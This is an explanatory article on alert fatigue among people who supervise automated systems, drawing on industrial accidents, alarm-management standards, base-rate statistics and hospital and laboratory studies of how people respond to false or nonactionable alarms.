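# Alert fatigue and notification design for people who supervise automated systems

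## What alert fatigue is and where it was first recognised

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's attention and response to alerts after they have received many of them, especially alerts that needed no response. It affects people who supervise automated systems, including operators in refinery control rooms, nurses on wards full of monitors, engineers on call for websites, and, more recently, people who hand tasks to AI agents. The best-documented early cases and the oldest body of guidance come from industrial control rooms.

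Most of the time, the supervisor of an automated system attends to other things while the system opens valves, doses a drug or restarts a server. The supervisor steps in when something happens that the system can't handle. Nobody could watch every valve, and sparing people from having to was much of the reason for automating. Supervisors therefore rely on notifications to learn when they are needed. A refinery operator may have spent the past hour looking at one tank when a horn and a flashing light alert him that another is overfilling.

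Every alert requires some work from the person who gets it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on plant alarms, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), divides the operator's part into detecting, diagnosing and responding. Noticing a flashing light takes a second, but working out why it is flashing can take much longer, and other lights may start flashing in the meantime.

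A *notification* is any message that a system sends its supervisor without being asked, such as a washing machine's text message that the cycle has finished. An *alert* is a notification meant to interrupt and to get prompt action, like a smoke alarm at night. Process plants and hospitals call it an alarm, and software teams call it a page. A *false alert* is one whose stated condition does not exist, such as a dashboard light that warns of a flat tyre when all four tyres are full. A *nonactionable alert* calls for no response from its recipient. All false alerts are nonactionable in this sense, but many nonactionable alerts are true, such as a phone alert at three in the morning that a banking app will be down for maintenance until five.

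An alarm can be accurate without being useful, so repairing every faulty sensor in a plant could still leave the operators with hundreds of useless alarms.

### Three problems with one name

People use the phrase "alert fatigue" for at least three different things.

Overload occurs when more alerts arrive than a person can read, let alone act on, even though every one of them may be true and important. Plant engineers call this an alarm flood. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines a flood as a rate of alarms greater than the operator can effectively manage. According to the guidance, the operator is then likely to register that something is wrong, abandon the alarms, and look for the cause by some other means. An operator may do this because he has run out of time, without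 being weary or sceptical of the alarms.

Loss of belief is a different mechanism, in which someone who has repeatedly checked the same warning and found nothing stops treating it as informative. The IChemE Safety Centre links this to alarm systems that perform badly while the plant is running normally, which lead operators to doubt that all the alarms are valid and to get into the habit of ignoring them. This can happen without a flood of alarms, and one detector that goes off wrongly every week could be enough. "Fatigue" is a poor word for this, since it is fairly sensible to discount a signal that is usually wrong, even though doing so is a mistake when the signal is correct.

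In reflexive dismissal, a person closes a familiar box before reading it, as most people do with cookie banners. They haven't decided whether to believe the warning, and if asked about its contents, they might well agree that it was accurate and worth having.

The National Library of Medicine's entry for *Alert Fatigue, Health Personnel*, in the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical papers, describes "mental fatigue" in health care providers who encounter numerous alerts and reminders. This definition fits overload reasonably well, but it poorly describes a clinician who has simply learned that a certain warning is usually wrong. Some researchers separate the possible causes. A 2017 study of primary care clinicians, summarised on AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, treated overall workload and repeated exposure to the same alert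 as two separate explanations for why clinicians override alerts.

These two problems need different remedies. Better sensors do not help when there are too many alarms and all of them are true, and reducing the number of alarms does not by itself restore trust in a detector with a bad record.

The three are hard to tell apart from the outside because in each case an alert arrived and nobody acted on it. They also overlap. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm*, an article in the offshore oil trade press, describes operators who effectively abandon an overloaded alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them. This behaviour looks the same as reflexive dismissal, but overload caused it.

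### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure rose, but then failed to close. Coolant escaped from the reactor system for more than two hours. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators believed the valve was shut. They also worried that the system was filling with water, and cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged.

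The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that over 100 alarms went off in the early stages of the accident. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones and identify the important ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell well behind events and at one point jammed, and information was permanently lost. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

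During the design stage, Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, recognised the danger of having too many alarms but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, a control room operator complained to his superiors about problems with the room, but the utility took no corrective action.

A shift supervisor at Three Mile Island told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. This may illustrate alert fatigue better than the hundred alarms during the accident do, because operators can't learn anything new from a lamp that is always on, and a panel full of such lamps teaches them to stop looking. Normal operation may have hidden how bad this was. The Commission thought the control room might be adequate for everyday running but called it "seriously deficient under accident conditions".

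It is difficult to say how much the alarms contributed to the damage. The inquiry listed them among many failings, including deficient training, inadequate emergency procedures, and warnings from a similar incident at another plant that never reached the people who needed them. The misleading valve light probably did more direct harm than the alarms. But the alarms clearly did not help, since the operators still did not know that the valve was open when over a hundred alarms were going off.

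### Milford Haven, 1994

The link between alarms and outcome is firmer in the second case. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, states outright that an excessive number of alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective.

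HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* reports that staff at Milford Haven faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident. In the last 11 minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, a count that ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries* repeats. That is 25 a minute, or about one every two and a half seconds. The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need ten minutes on average to evaluate one alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. At 25 alarms a minute, the operators could not have read them, whether or not they trusted them.

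Whereas the operators at Three Mile Island thought an open valve was closed, the control system at Milford Haven showed a control valve as open when it was shut. Milford Haven's control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process, so an operator who gave up on the alarm list had little else to rely on. As at Three Mile Island, alarms were one cause among several. HSE also blames poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

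### When alarms became free

Alarms multiplied partly because they became cheaper to add. On an old control panel, each alarm had its own lamp and wiring. In Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms* (2019), Nicholas Sands, a DuPont engineer and co-chair of the committee responsible for the American alarm standard, recalls that adding one used to cost $5,000. After plants moved to computer-based control systems, adding one cost nothing.

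Because alarms were free, people added many of them. Sands remembers the feeling that a plant wasn't getting its money's worth out of the new system unless it used all the alarms. When he started at DuPont, even the routine switching of a pump on or off came with a high alarm and a low alarm. Meanwhile, plants were justifying the new systems by cutting the number of operators by about 75%. At that figure, each remaining operator would have had four times as many alarms to deal with even if none had been added.

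People did add alarms. OE Digital reports a control system on one offshore platform with more than 10,000 of them. At Sands's old price, 10,000 alarms would have cost $50 million, which probably no one would have approved.

The falling cost of alarms does not fully explain alarm overload, which occurred even when alarms were expensive. In *The Evolution of Alarm Management*, on the International Society of Automation's blog, Bill Hollifield argues that the trouble started when computers brought thousands of "free" alarms. Before the 1990s, on his account, alarm systems were boxes of light bulbs on the wall, and each alarm was at least marginally justified. Hollifield works for a company that sells alarm-management software, but he was also there for much of this history, and his outline matches what Sands describes. However, the Three Mile Island control room dated from the earlier period,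 and its hundreds of alarms, dozens of them permanently lit, overwhelmed its operators in 1979. High costs keep out frivolous alarms, but a fault spreading through a plant can still set off a hundred justified ones at once. Free alarms made an existing problem much bigger, and probably much more common in ordinary running, where the effects on operators' beliefs and habits build up.

### The standards

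Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* traces the regulator HSE's more critical approach to alarms, and the guidance that followed, to the explosion at Milford Haven. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems, which engineers call EEMUA 191. Revised editions came out in 2007 and 2013, and the fourth and current edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

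Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, also found "unsatisfactory conditions" in alarm systems on the country's production installations. It responded with *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), which set out what a working system should do. The United States got ISA-18.2 in June 2009, which Chemical Processing's *Alarm Management* calls the first true standard on the subject applicable to American companies. An international version, IEC 62682, followed in October 2014, and the IEC replaced it with a second edition in December 2022.

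ISA-18.2 added the idea of a life cycle, in which a company keeps reviewing its alarms instead of cleaning them up once. According to ProcessOnline, the committee borrowed this approach from safety engineering, where a company reviews a protective system for as long as the plant runs. The standard also defines an alarm by the timely response it requires, which excludes much of what plants had been putting on operators' screens.

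The word "alert" confuses newcomers because its meaning varies by industry. EEMUA's guide groups alerts with events and prompts, as similar functions that rank below alarms. Almost everywhere outside the process industries, "alert" means the urgent notification itself.

### The same problem in other trades

Hospitals encountered alert fatigue as they computerised. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer for clinicians last reviewed in 2024, links the problem to the rapid spread of computers in health care. Nurses hear alarms from bedside monitors, and doctors get warnings from prescribing software about drug interactions and doses. The prescribing warnings usually appear in a box that the doctor has to close before the order goes through, so reflexive dismissal is a particular worry with them.

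In software operations, an alert is a page, often sent to an engineer who is asleep. Monitoring programs track error rates, response times and disk space, and adding an alert takes only a few lines of configuration. Security teams work through queues of events that detection software has flagged as suspicious. An attack can look much like an employee logging in from a hotel, so analysts spend time on alerts about legitimate work and come to trust the alerts less.

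Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, experience alert fatigue from approval prompts. The agent pauses before an action, such as running a command or sending an email, until the user allows or refuses it. Unlike an industrial plant, which keeps running when an operator ignores a control-room alarm, the agent stays paused until the user responds, and the quickest way to get it working again is to click "allow".

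## Why people stop responding to alerts

People stop trusting alerts partly for psychological reasons, but the problem starts with the base rate of faults. When a fault is rare, most alerts about it can be false even if the detector is excellent.

### Rare faults make most alerts false

The *positive predictive value* of an alert is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. It depends on three quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of checks in which the fault is really there. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of real faults that set off an alert. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of fault-free checks that set one off anyway. Then:

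positive predictive value = (*p* × *d*) ÷ [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

The first term counts the real alerts, and the bracket counts all the alerts, real and false.

A monitoring program that sounds very accurate can still produce mostly false alerts when faults are rare. In a hypothetical example, a program checks a machine 100,000 times, and a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The program catches 99% of faults and raises a false alert in 1% of healthy checks. It therefore produces 99 alerts from the 100 checks with a fault and 999 from the 99,900 healthy checks. Of the 1,098 alerts the supervisor gets, 99 are real, or about 9%.

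With ten false alerts for every real one, there is about a 15% chance at any given moment that the next twenty alerts will all be false. A supervisor who has just sat through twenty false alerts will not be reassured to hear that the program is 99% accurate. That figure is the chance of an alert when there is a fault, but the supervisor needs to know the chance of a fault when there is an alert, which here is only about 9%.

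The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. For example, an engineer can raise the vibration limit that triggers an alert. The table continues the example with the same machine and detector. It assumes the textbook model, in which readings from healthy and faulty machines follow two bell curves of equal width.

| False-alarm rate | Faults detected | Real alerts | False alerts | Faults missed | Share of alerts that are real |
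|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99 | 999 | 1 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 94 | 100 | 6 | about 48% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 82 | 10 | 18 | about 89% |

The strictest setting cuts the alerts from 1,098 to 92, and nearly nine in ten of those 92 are real. But it misses 18 faults, while the loosest setting misses one. That trade-off is good for a washing machine but probably not for a reactor valve. The choice also depends on who gets the blame. According to AHRQ PSNet, makers of prescribing software have been reluctant to remove warnings because they fear being liable if a patient is harmed without one. A designer with the same fear will tend to pick the loosest setting.

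Sometimes no acceptable threshold solves the problem. If the fault were present in one check in a million, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real even at the strictest setting in the table. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) describe this problem in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Engineers had reliable, cheap radars and accurate detection algorithms by then, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings would come before a real collision. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. A low positive predictive value therefore doesn't prove that the detector was badly built.

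### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

When false alerts lead people to stop responding, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, after the fable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) traces the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in the early 1980s. In his laboratory, people were warned of an electric shock that was then cancelled, and the next warning frightened them less.

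A supervisor could feel no fear and still answer every alert, though. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how people responded to alarms. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms from civilian cockpits, at three levels of urgency. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true.

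About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, which is called *probability matching*. They answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true and three-quarters when three-quarters were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

Matching, or answering alarms at the rate they are true, is a strange strategy if the alarms all look alike. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers every one is right 75% of the time, while a person who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When only 25% are true, a person who matches ignores three out of four alarms, including three out of four of the real ones unless they have some other way to tell real alarms from false ones.

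Answering an unreliable alarm now and then can still be useful, because someone who never answers it will never find out that an engineer has fixed it. The students also had little at stake, so a refinery operator might not ignore three-quarters of the alerts from a fire alarm that is 25% reliable. The experiment does show how closely people track reliability, even while busy with something else.

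### Compliance and reliance

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, separated the two kinds of trust involved. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines *compliance* as the tendency to do what an alert calls for and *reliance* as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. Someone who gets out of bed when a smoke alarm sounds is complying with it, and someone who sleeps soundly because it is silent is relying on it.

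A simple theory is that false alerts make people less likely to act on alerts (compliance), while misses make them less likely to trust silence (reliance). That would be the sensible way to react. In the illustration, the machine monitor's silence is correct more than 99.9% of the time at every setting, so a supervisor fed up with its false alerts would still have good reason to relax when it is quiet.

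In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave like this. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some had no help, and others had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure.

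Each student did 80 scored 30-second trials, and the gauge failed in 40 of them. One version of the aid was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alerts. A third gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 60% of trials. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

Students who had the aid with false alerts were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose aid missed failures, and worse than students with no aid. They scored 2.04 on the standard measure of sensitivity, where higher is better, compared with 2.61 for students with the miss-prone aid and 3.03 for those with none. This fits an older result by Sorkin and Woods, which Wickens and Colcombe cite, that a person and a machine together may outperform the person alone only if the machine's false-alarm rate is fairly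 low.

False alerts make people less likely to trust an aid's silence (reliance) as well as its alerts (compliance). This contradicts the theory that false alerts affect only compliance. Dixon and colleagues measured students' joystick errors in the seconds before any failure or alert, when students who relied on the aid should have ignored the gauge. Students whose aid was prone to false alerts steered worse in those seconds than students with a perfect aid. They were apparently checking the gauge even when the aid was silent, although it never missed a failure. Misses seemed to affect only reliance.

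An earlier experiment had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone. According to a summary by Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alerts drew the pilots' eyes toward the raw gauges and away from their other tasks. People seem to form one opinion of a detector and apply it to everything it does. However, not every laboratory gets the same pattern, and some experiments have found that misses lower compliance too.

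The students whose aid was prone to false alerts reported a failure after 93% of its true alerts and only 35% of its false ones, so they were mostly checking the gauge and deciding for themselves rather than simply ignoring the aid. They had at least 18 seconds to do this. The false alerts did harm mainly by causing extra checking, worse steering and mistakes. A designer who counted only ignored alerts would have missed these effects.

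The experiment was small, with about eight students in each group, and the difference in steering between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. Failures also occurred in half of all trials, far more often than in a real plant. Where faults are rare, supervisors see a much higher proportion of false alerts than these students did.

### Nurses on video

Hospitals are a harder test because the alarms concern real patients and professionals answer them. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) describes a study at a children's hospital that used up to six small cameras in each of 40 patients' rooms to record 36 nurses for 210 hours. Half the patients were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and half were on an ordinary ward. The monitors and other equipment produced 5,070 alarms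 during the recordings.

Reviewers watched the recordings and judged whether each alarm described the patient's state correctly and whether it was actionable. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Among alarms about patients' conditions, 75.6% of those in intensive care were correct, but only 12.9% were actionable. On the ward, 38.9% were correct and 1.0% were actionable. Of the 266 heart-rate alarms on the ward, 87.2% were correct but none were actionable.

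Alerts can have a high positive predictive value and still be nearly useless. For the heart-rate alarms, the problem was where the limits were set, or the decision to sound an alarm at all.

Bonafide and colleagues looked at alarms for potentially life-threatening conditions that went off while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and compared this with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

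| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response was ten times slower after 80 or more nonactionable alarms than after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median barely changed and was shortest after 80 or more, but the slow responses became much slower. In a statistical model of all the response times, responses slowed in both settings as the number of earlier nonactionable alarms rose. The difference between 30 to 79 alarms and 80 or more was not significant in either setting, and the 80-or-more group in intensive care included response times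 for only 27 alarms.

This is probably the best-known field evidence for alert fatigue, but it is suggestive at most. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurse was or how sick the patient was. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be slow because she has been in and out of that room all morning and another child now needs her. The nurses also knew they were on camera, and four of the 36 said this made them respond faster. To separate fatigue from workload, researchers would have to vary the number of alarms and measure response times.

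The nurses' phones were part of the problem. Most of these alarms also sent the nurse a text message, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse down the corridor could not tell a dangerous heart rhythm from a loose sensor. She could judge only by that patient's previous alarms, and after 80 useless ones she had little reason to expect the next to be useful.

A larger study by the same group filmed 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* that 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

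Some staff switch alarms off rather than just answering them slowly. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on wearable monitors, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed, though these counts reveal little about the size of the effects. In some of the hospitals, people deliberately switched alarms off or avoided them because of earlier experience with exhausted nurses. A heavy workload can explain a slow answer much more easily than it can explain switching an alarm off.

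### Workload, repetition and habit

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for overridden alerts: overall workload and repeated exposure to the same alert. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings of drug interactions and allergies.

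The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders. The median acceptance rate for the drug warnings was 0.0%, which left almost no room for it to fall, so a decline would be easier to detect in the reminders.

Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted about the same share of reminders as other clinicians. But each additional reminder in a visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting any given one. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient in the same year, and each five-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 10% lower chance of acceptance.

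The 30% drop in acceptance could result from limited time rather than fatigue. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the median in this study, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If adding a fourth reminder cuts her acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, she accepts 0.56 per visit, almost the same number as before. A clinician who has time to deal with only one or two extra matters in a visit would show the same falling percentage even if she weren't fatigued.

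Most people who override an alert once will override it again, so repeating it mainly adds another click. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, meaning that people respond to an alert when it is new but respond less over time. They tracked six new reminders month by month. Only the response to a flu vaccination reminder started high and then fell, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The researchers concluded that desensitisation was not the explanation.

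That conclusion seems too strong for a study of six reminders and 46 clinicians. These clinicians were getting more than 4,000 reminders a year before the new ones were introduced. If they had grown used to pop-ups in general, they would have been less responsive to a new one from its first day, and its acceptance rate would not have started high and then fallen. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment with the opposite result, in which doctors' response to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

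This section has so far treated an override as a sign of fatigue. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed the people who do the overriding, in this case 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites, about the alerts in their record systems.

The doctors described three experiences with alerts. Sometimes they did not notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it from its title, colour or layout and closed it without reading the rest. Sometimes they had to work hard to understand what it meant and what to do about it. Only the last experience consistently felt tiring. One doctor compared closing alerts to "whack-a-mole", but many thought dismissing them quickly was efficient and often did not feel fatigued by it.

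The term "alert fatigue" doesn't quite fit, since the behaviour that researchers usually count as fatigue often doesn't feel like it. Newton and colleagues suggest that overriding alerts quickly may even protect doctors from exhaustion. It can still be dangerous, because a doctor who recognises alerts by their shape will sometimes mistake one for another. The interviewees mentioned that allergy warnings and drug-interaction warnings often looked the same.

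Several of the reasons doctors gave for ignoring alerts had little to do with how many they received. When an alert went to a whole team, each member could assume that someone else would handle it. When a senior doctor had already told a junior to prescribe a drug, the junior clicked through the warning because the decision wasn't really hers. New doctors watched their colleagues click "skip" and learned to do the same. One interviewee reasoned that a truly important alert would not have a "not now" button.

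The doctors also said that desensitisation gradually returned, even after a mistake had scared them into reading alerts properly. This seems to conflict with the New York result, but the two studies measured different things, and a doctor could accept a steady share of reminders for years while reading less and less of each one. Newton and colleagues did not check what the doctors said in interviews against records of what they clicked, and people don't report their own habits very accurately.

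### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 such alerts at American control centres and found that 45% were false. If false alerts always produced a cry-wolf effect, in which people learn to disregard alerts, it should be common among these controllers.

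Air traffic control centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody acted on, but there was no evidence that controllers ignored real ones or were slower to respond. Controllers mostly ignored alerts that needed no action, often because they had already told a pilot to change course before the alert sounded.

The likely reason is that controllers watch the same traffic as the alerting system and can judge for themselves whether it is right. The students with the joystick could also check, by looking at the gauge, but the nurse in the corridor with "monitor" on her phone could not. A false conflict alert is also often understandable, because the two aircraft really were close. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, a study of collision warnings in cars, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which go off at random and make no sense to the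 driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to a situation that the algorithm classified as dangerous and the driver did not. It seems reasonable that people would forgive unnecessary alarms more easily.

Most tornado warnings are false alarms, and researchers disagree about whether this matters. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with between 12% and 29% more expected deaths.

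Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking shelter. Residents' beliefs about that share were also unrelated to the actual figure.

These results are hard to reconcile. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which nobody can misreport, but they did not observe anyone deciding whether to shelter, and areas with many false warnings may differ in ways their model left out. Lim and colleagues asked about behaviour directly, but people may say they take shelter when they actually go out on the porch to look. The survey does pose a problem for the cry-wolf explanation, because it is unclear how a false-alarm rate could change the behaviour of people who have no idea what it is. But Bliss's students tracked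 their alarms' reliability well after many examples in a short time. A household that gets a few warnings a year has much less to learn from, so a strong effect on hospital wards may be compatible with a weak one in Alabama.

### When ignoring an alert is sensible

Answering an alert takes time away from other work. If the time spent checking is worth *C*, and answering a real alert prevents a loss *L*, then answering is worthwhile on average when positive predictive value × *L* is greater than *C*. (If some real alerts need no action, the share of alerts that are actionable should replace positive predictive value.) At the 9% in the first illustration, the loss has to be more than 11 times the value of the time spent checking. Many faults meet that test. Many others don't, so a supervisor who ignores a 9% alert about a full disk on a spare server may be making a sound decision.

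The same calculation looks different on a children's ward, where a missed alarm could lead to a child's death. But answering every alarm also takes more time than it seems. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about one in 235. If each alarm took a nurse two minutes (an illustrative figure), she would spend almost eight hours answering alarms for each actionable one, and her other patients would be without her during that time. A hospital that told nurses to answer every alarm immediately would be asking for something impossible.

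People may ignore alerts because they have judged them correctly, so a low response rate does not by itself prove fatigue. AHRQ PSNet says that clinicians should ignore most prescribing alerts because most have no clinical consequence. Better evidence of fatigue would be that people also miss real alerts, or that they ignore more alerts than the reliability and stakes justify. The air traffic study found no missed real alerts. The New York study could not identify any because nobody had reviewed its 1.6 million alerts to see which overrides were mistakes.

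People can be right to ignore most alerts and still cause serious harm, because the same habit leads them to ignore the one that matters. AHRQ PSNet describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. Colleagues had advised the doctor who ordered it to "just ignore the alerts". That was probably good advice for most of the alerts the doctor saw, but it would not have helped the doctor recognise the exception.

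## Deciding whether an event deserves a notification

A doctor would notice the one dangerous warning more easily if the other warnings were worth reading too, so somebody has to decide in advance which events justify an interruption. The usual test is whether an alert would be *actionable*, meaning that it calls for a response that the recipient can make in the time available and that would change the outcome. Process plants have the most formal version of this test. Software teams use a similar one but have different ideas about what a good response is.

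### What counts as a response

The American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, as quoted by the control-system manufacturer ABB, defines an alarm as a signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a response". The 2016 edition uses the phrase "requiring a timely response", according to *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a guide from Emerson, another manufacturer.

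By this definition, a message for the maintenance department isn't an alarm, because it isn't meant for the operator. Neither is a message that a pump has switched on as planned, because nothing is wrong.

What else the definition excludes depends on what counts as a response. Emerson doesn't count acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system correct the problem, or writing a logbook entry, because none of these affects what happens next. It does count starting a backup pump or opening a valve by hand. Rockwell Automation's *Proper alarm management helps prevent unplanned downtime* adds that being "good to know" doesn't justify an alarm. All three companies sell alarm-management products, so they benefit when plants decide their alarms need work. But EEMUA, which represents companies that run plants, also wants every alarm to have a defined response.

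Plants apply the definition through *rationalisation*, a review in which operators, engineers and safety specialists examine each alarm. Emerson's version has five conditions. Something abnormal must have happened, and it must lead to harm or loss if nobody acts. The operator must have an effective action available and enough time to take it. The alarm must make sense in the plant's current operating state and must not duplicate another alarm. The team considers deleting any alarm that fails one of these conditions.

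### One alarm kept and one deleted

Emerson describes a steam generator that boils water using heat from a hot process stream and has several alarms, including one for low water level. Emerson gives the outcome of the review but not the discussion, so the reasoning and times here are illustrative.

The team first asks what happens if nobody acts. The water boils away, and the hot stream flows downstream uncooled, where it damages equipment. The operator can prevent this by starting the backup water pump. If the damage would begin 12 minutes after the alarm, and the operator needs four minutes to notice the alarm, work out that the main pump has failed and start the backup, the team keeps the alarm because there is enough time to act.

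An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how little time there is to prevent it. Teams usually look up the priority in a grid, with time bands such as "under 5 minutes" and "5 to 15 minutes". A generator alarm that warns of serious damage within 12 minutes would probably get a high priority, and Emerson gives it one. Emerson gives low steam pressure in the same generator a low priority. Operators use priority to decide which alarm to deal with first, not which ones to ignore, so marking a useless alarm "low" doesn't justify keeping it.

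The team also has to choose the water level at which the alarm sounds. An earlier warning gives the operator more time to respond, but if he has 40 minutes, he may acknowledge the alarm, turn to something more pressing and forget it. The Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, describes this as a known problem in its *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016).

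A low water level in a steam generator doesn't matter when operators have bypassed the generator, so the control system suppresses the low-level alarm. It treats the generator as running if at least two of three flows (the hot stream, the incoming water and the steam) are above their limits, so one faulty meter can't silence the alarm. The high-level alarm stays enabled during a bypass because an idle generator isn't expected to fill up.

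The second alarm, from a worked example by the Energy Institute, sounds when the temperature in a processing column falls to 12°C. The instruments are in an exposed place, so it also sounds on cold days. The plant's procedure requires staff to run the process below 12°C, and they often switch the alarm off because it would otherwise be on nearly all the time. The plant still listed it as a high-priority alarm.

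The Energy Institute uses this example to show how to score an alarm's usability and doesn't say whether to delete the alarm. But the 12°C limit doesn't meet Emerson's conditions. A reading below it is normal, nothing bad follows on a cold day, and the operator can only override the alarm. The same alarm also responds to a sudden drop in temperature, which might be significant. A sensible team would delete the fixed limit and review the sudden drop as a separate alarm.

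Before deleting an alarm, the team has to check whether a safety study depends on it. The Energy Institute describes an organisation that removed or downgraded alarms on the advice of experienced operators, then had to reinstate several after a risk assessment showed they were part of the plant's planned protection. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits some combinations of alarm and operator with reducing a risk by a factor of up to ten. Deleting such an alarm because it rarely sounds could make an accident up to ten times as likely without any visible change in the control room.

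Rationalising the alarms on a typical unit can occupy two operators, a supervisor and two engineers for up to eight weeks, according to Emerson, which offers to do most of the work itself. For an existing plant, the IChemE Safety Centre accepts starting with fixes to the alarms that repeat most often, which takes less work and quickly reduces the noise. But the most important alarms are usually among the rarest, as the Energy Institute points out, so a team that works only from the top of the frequency list may never review them.

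The review also does not assess how often an alarm will be false. Emerson advises teams to assume that an alarm has happened or can happen, and not to spend time on how probable it is, which keeps meetings short. However, the team has only judged what to do when the water is low, so the low-water alarm could pass every test and still be false nine times out of ten.

### Rules for waking an engineer

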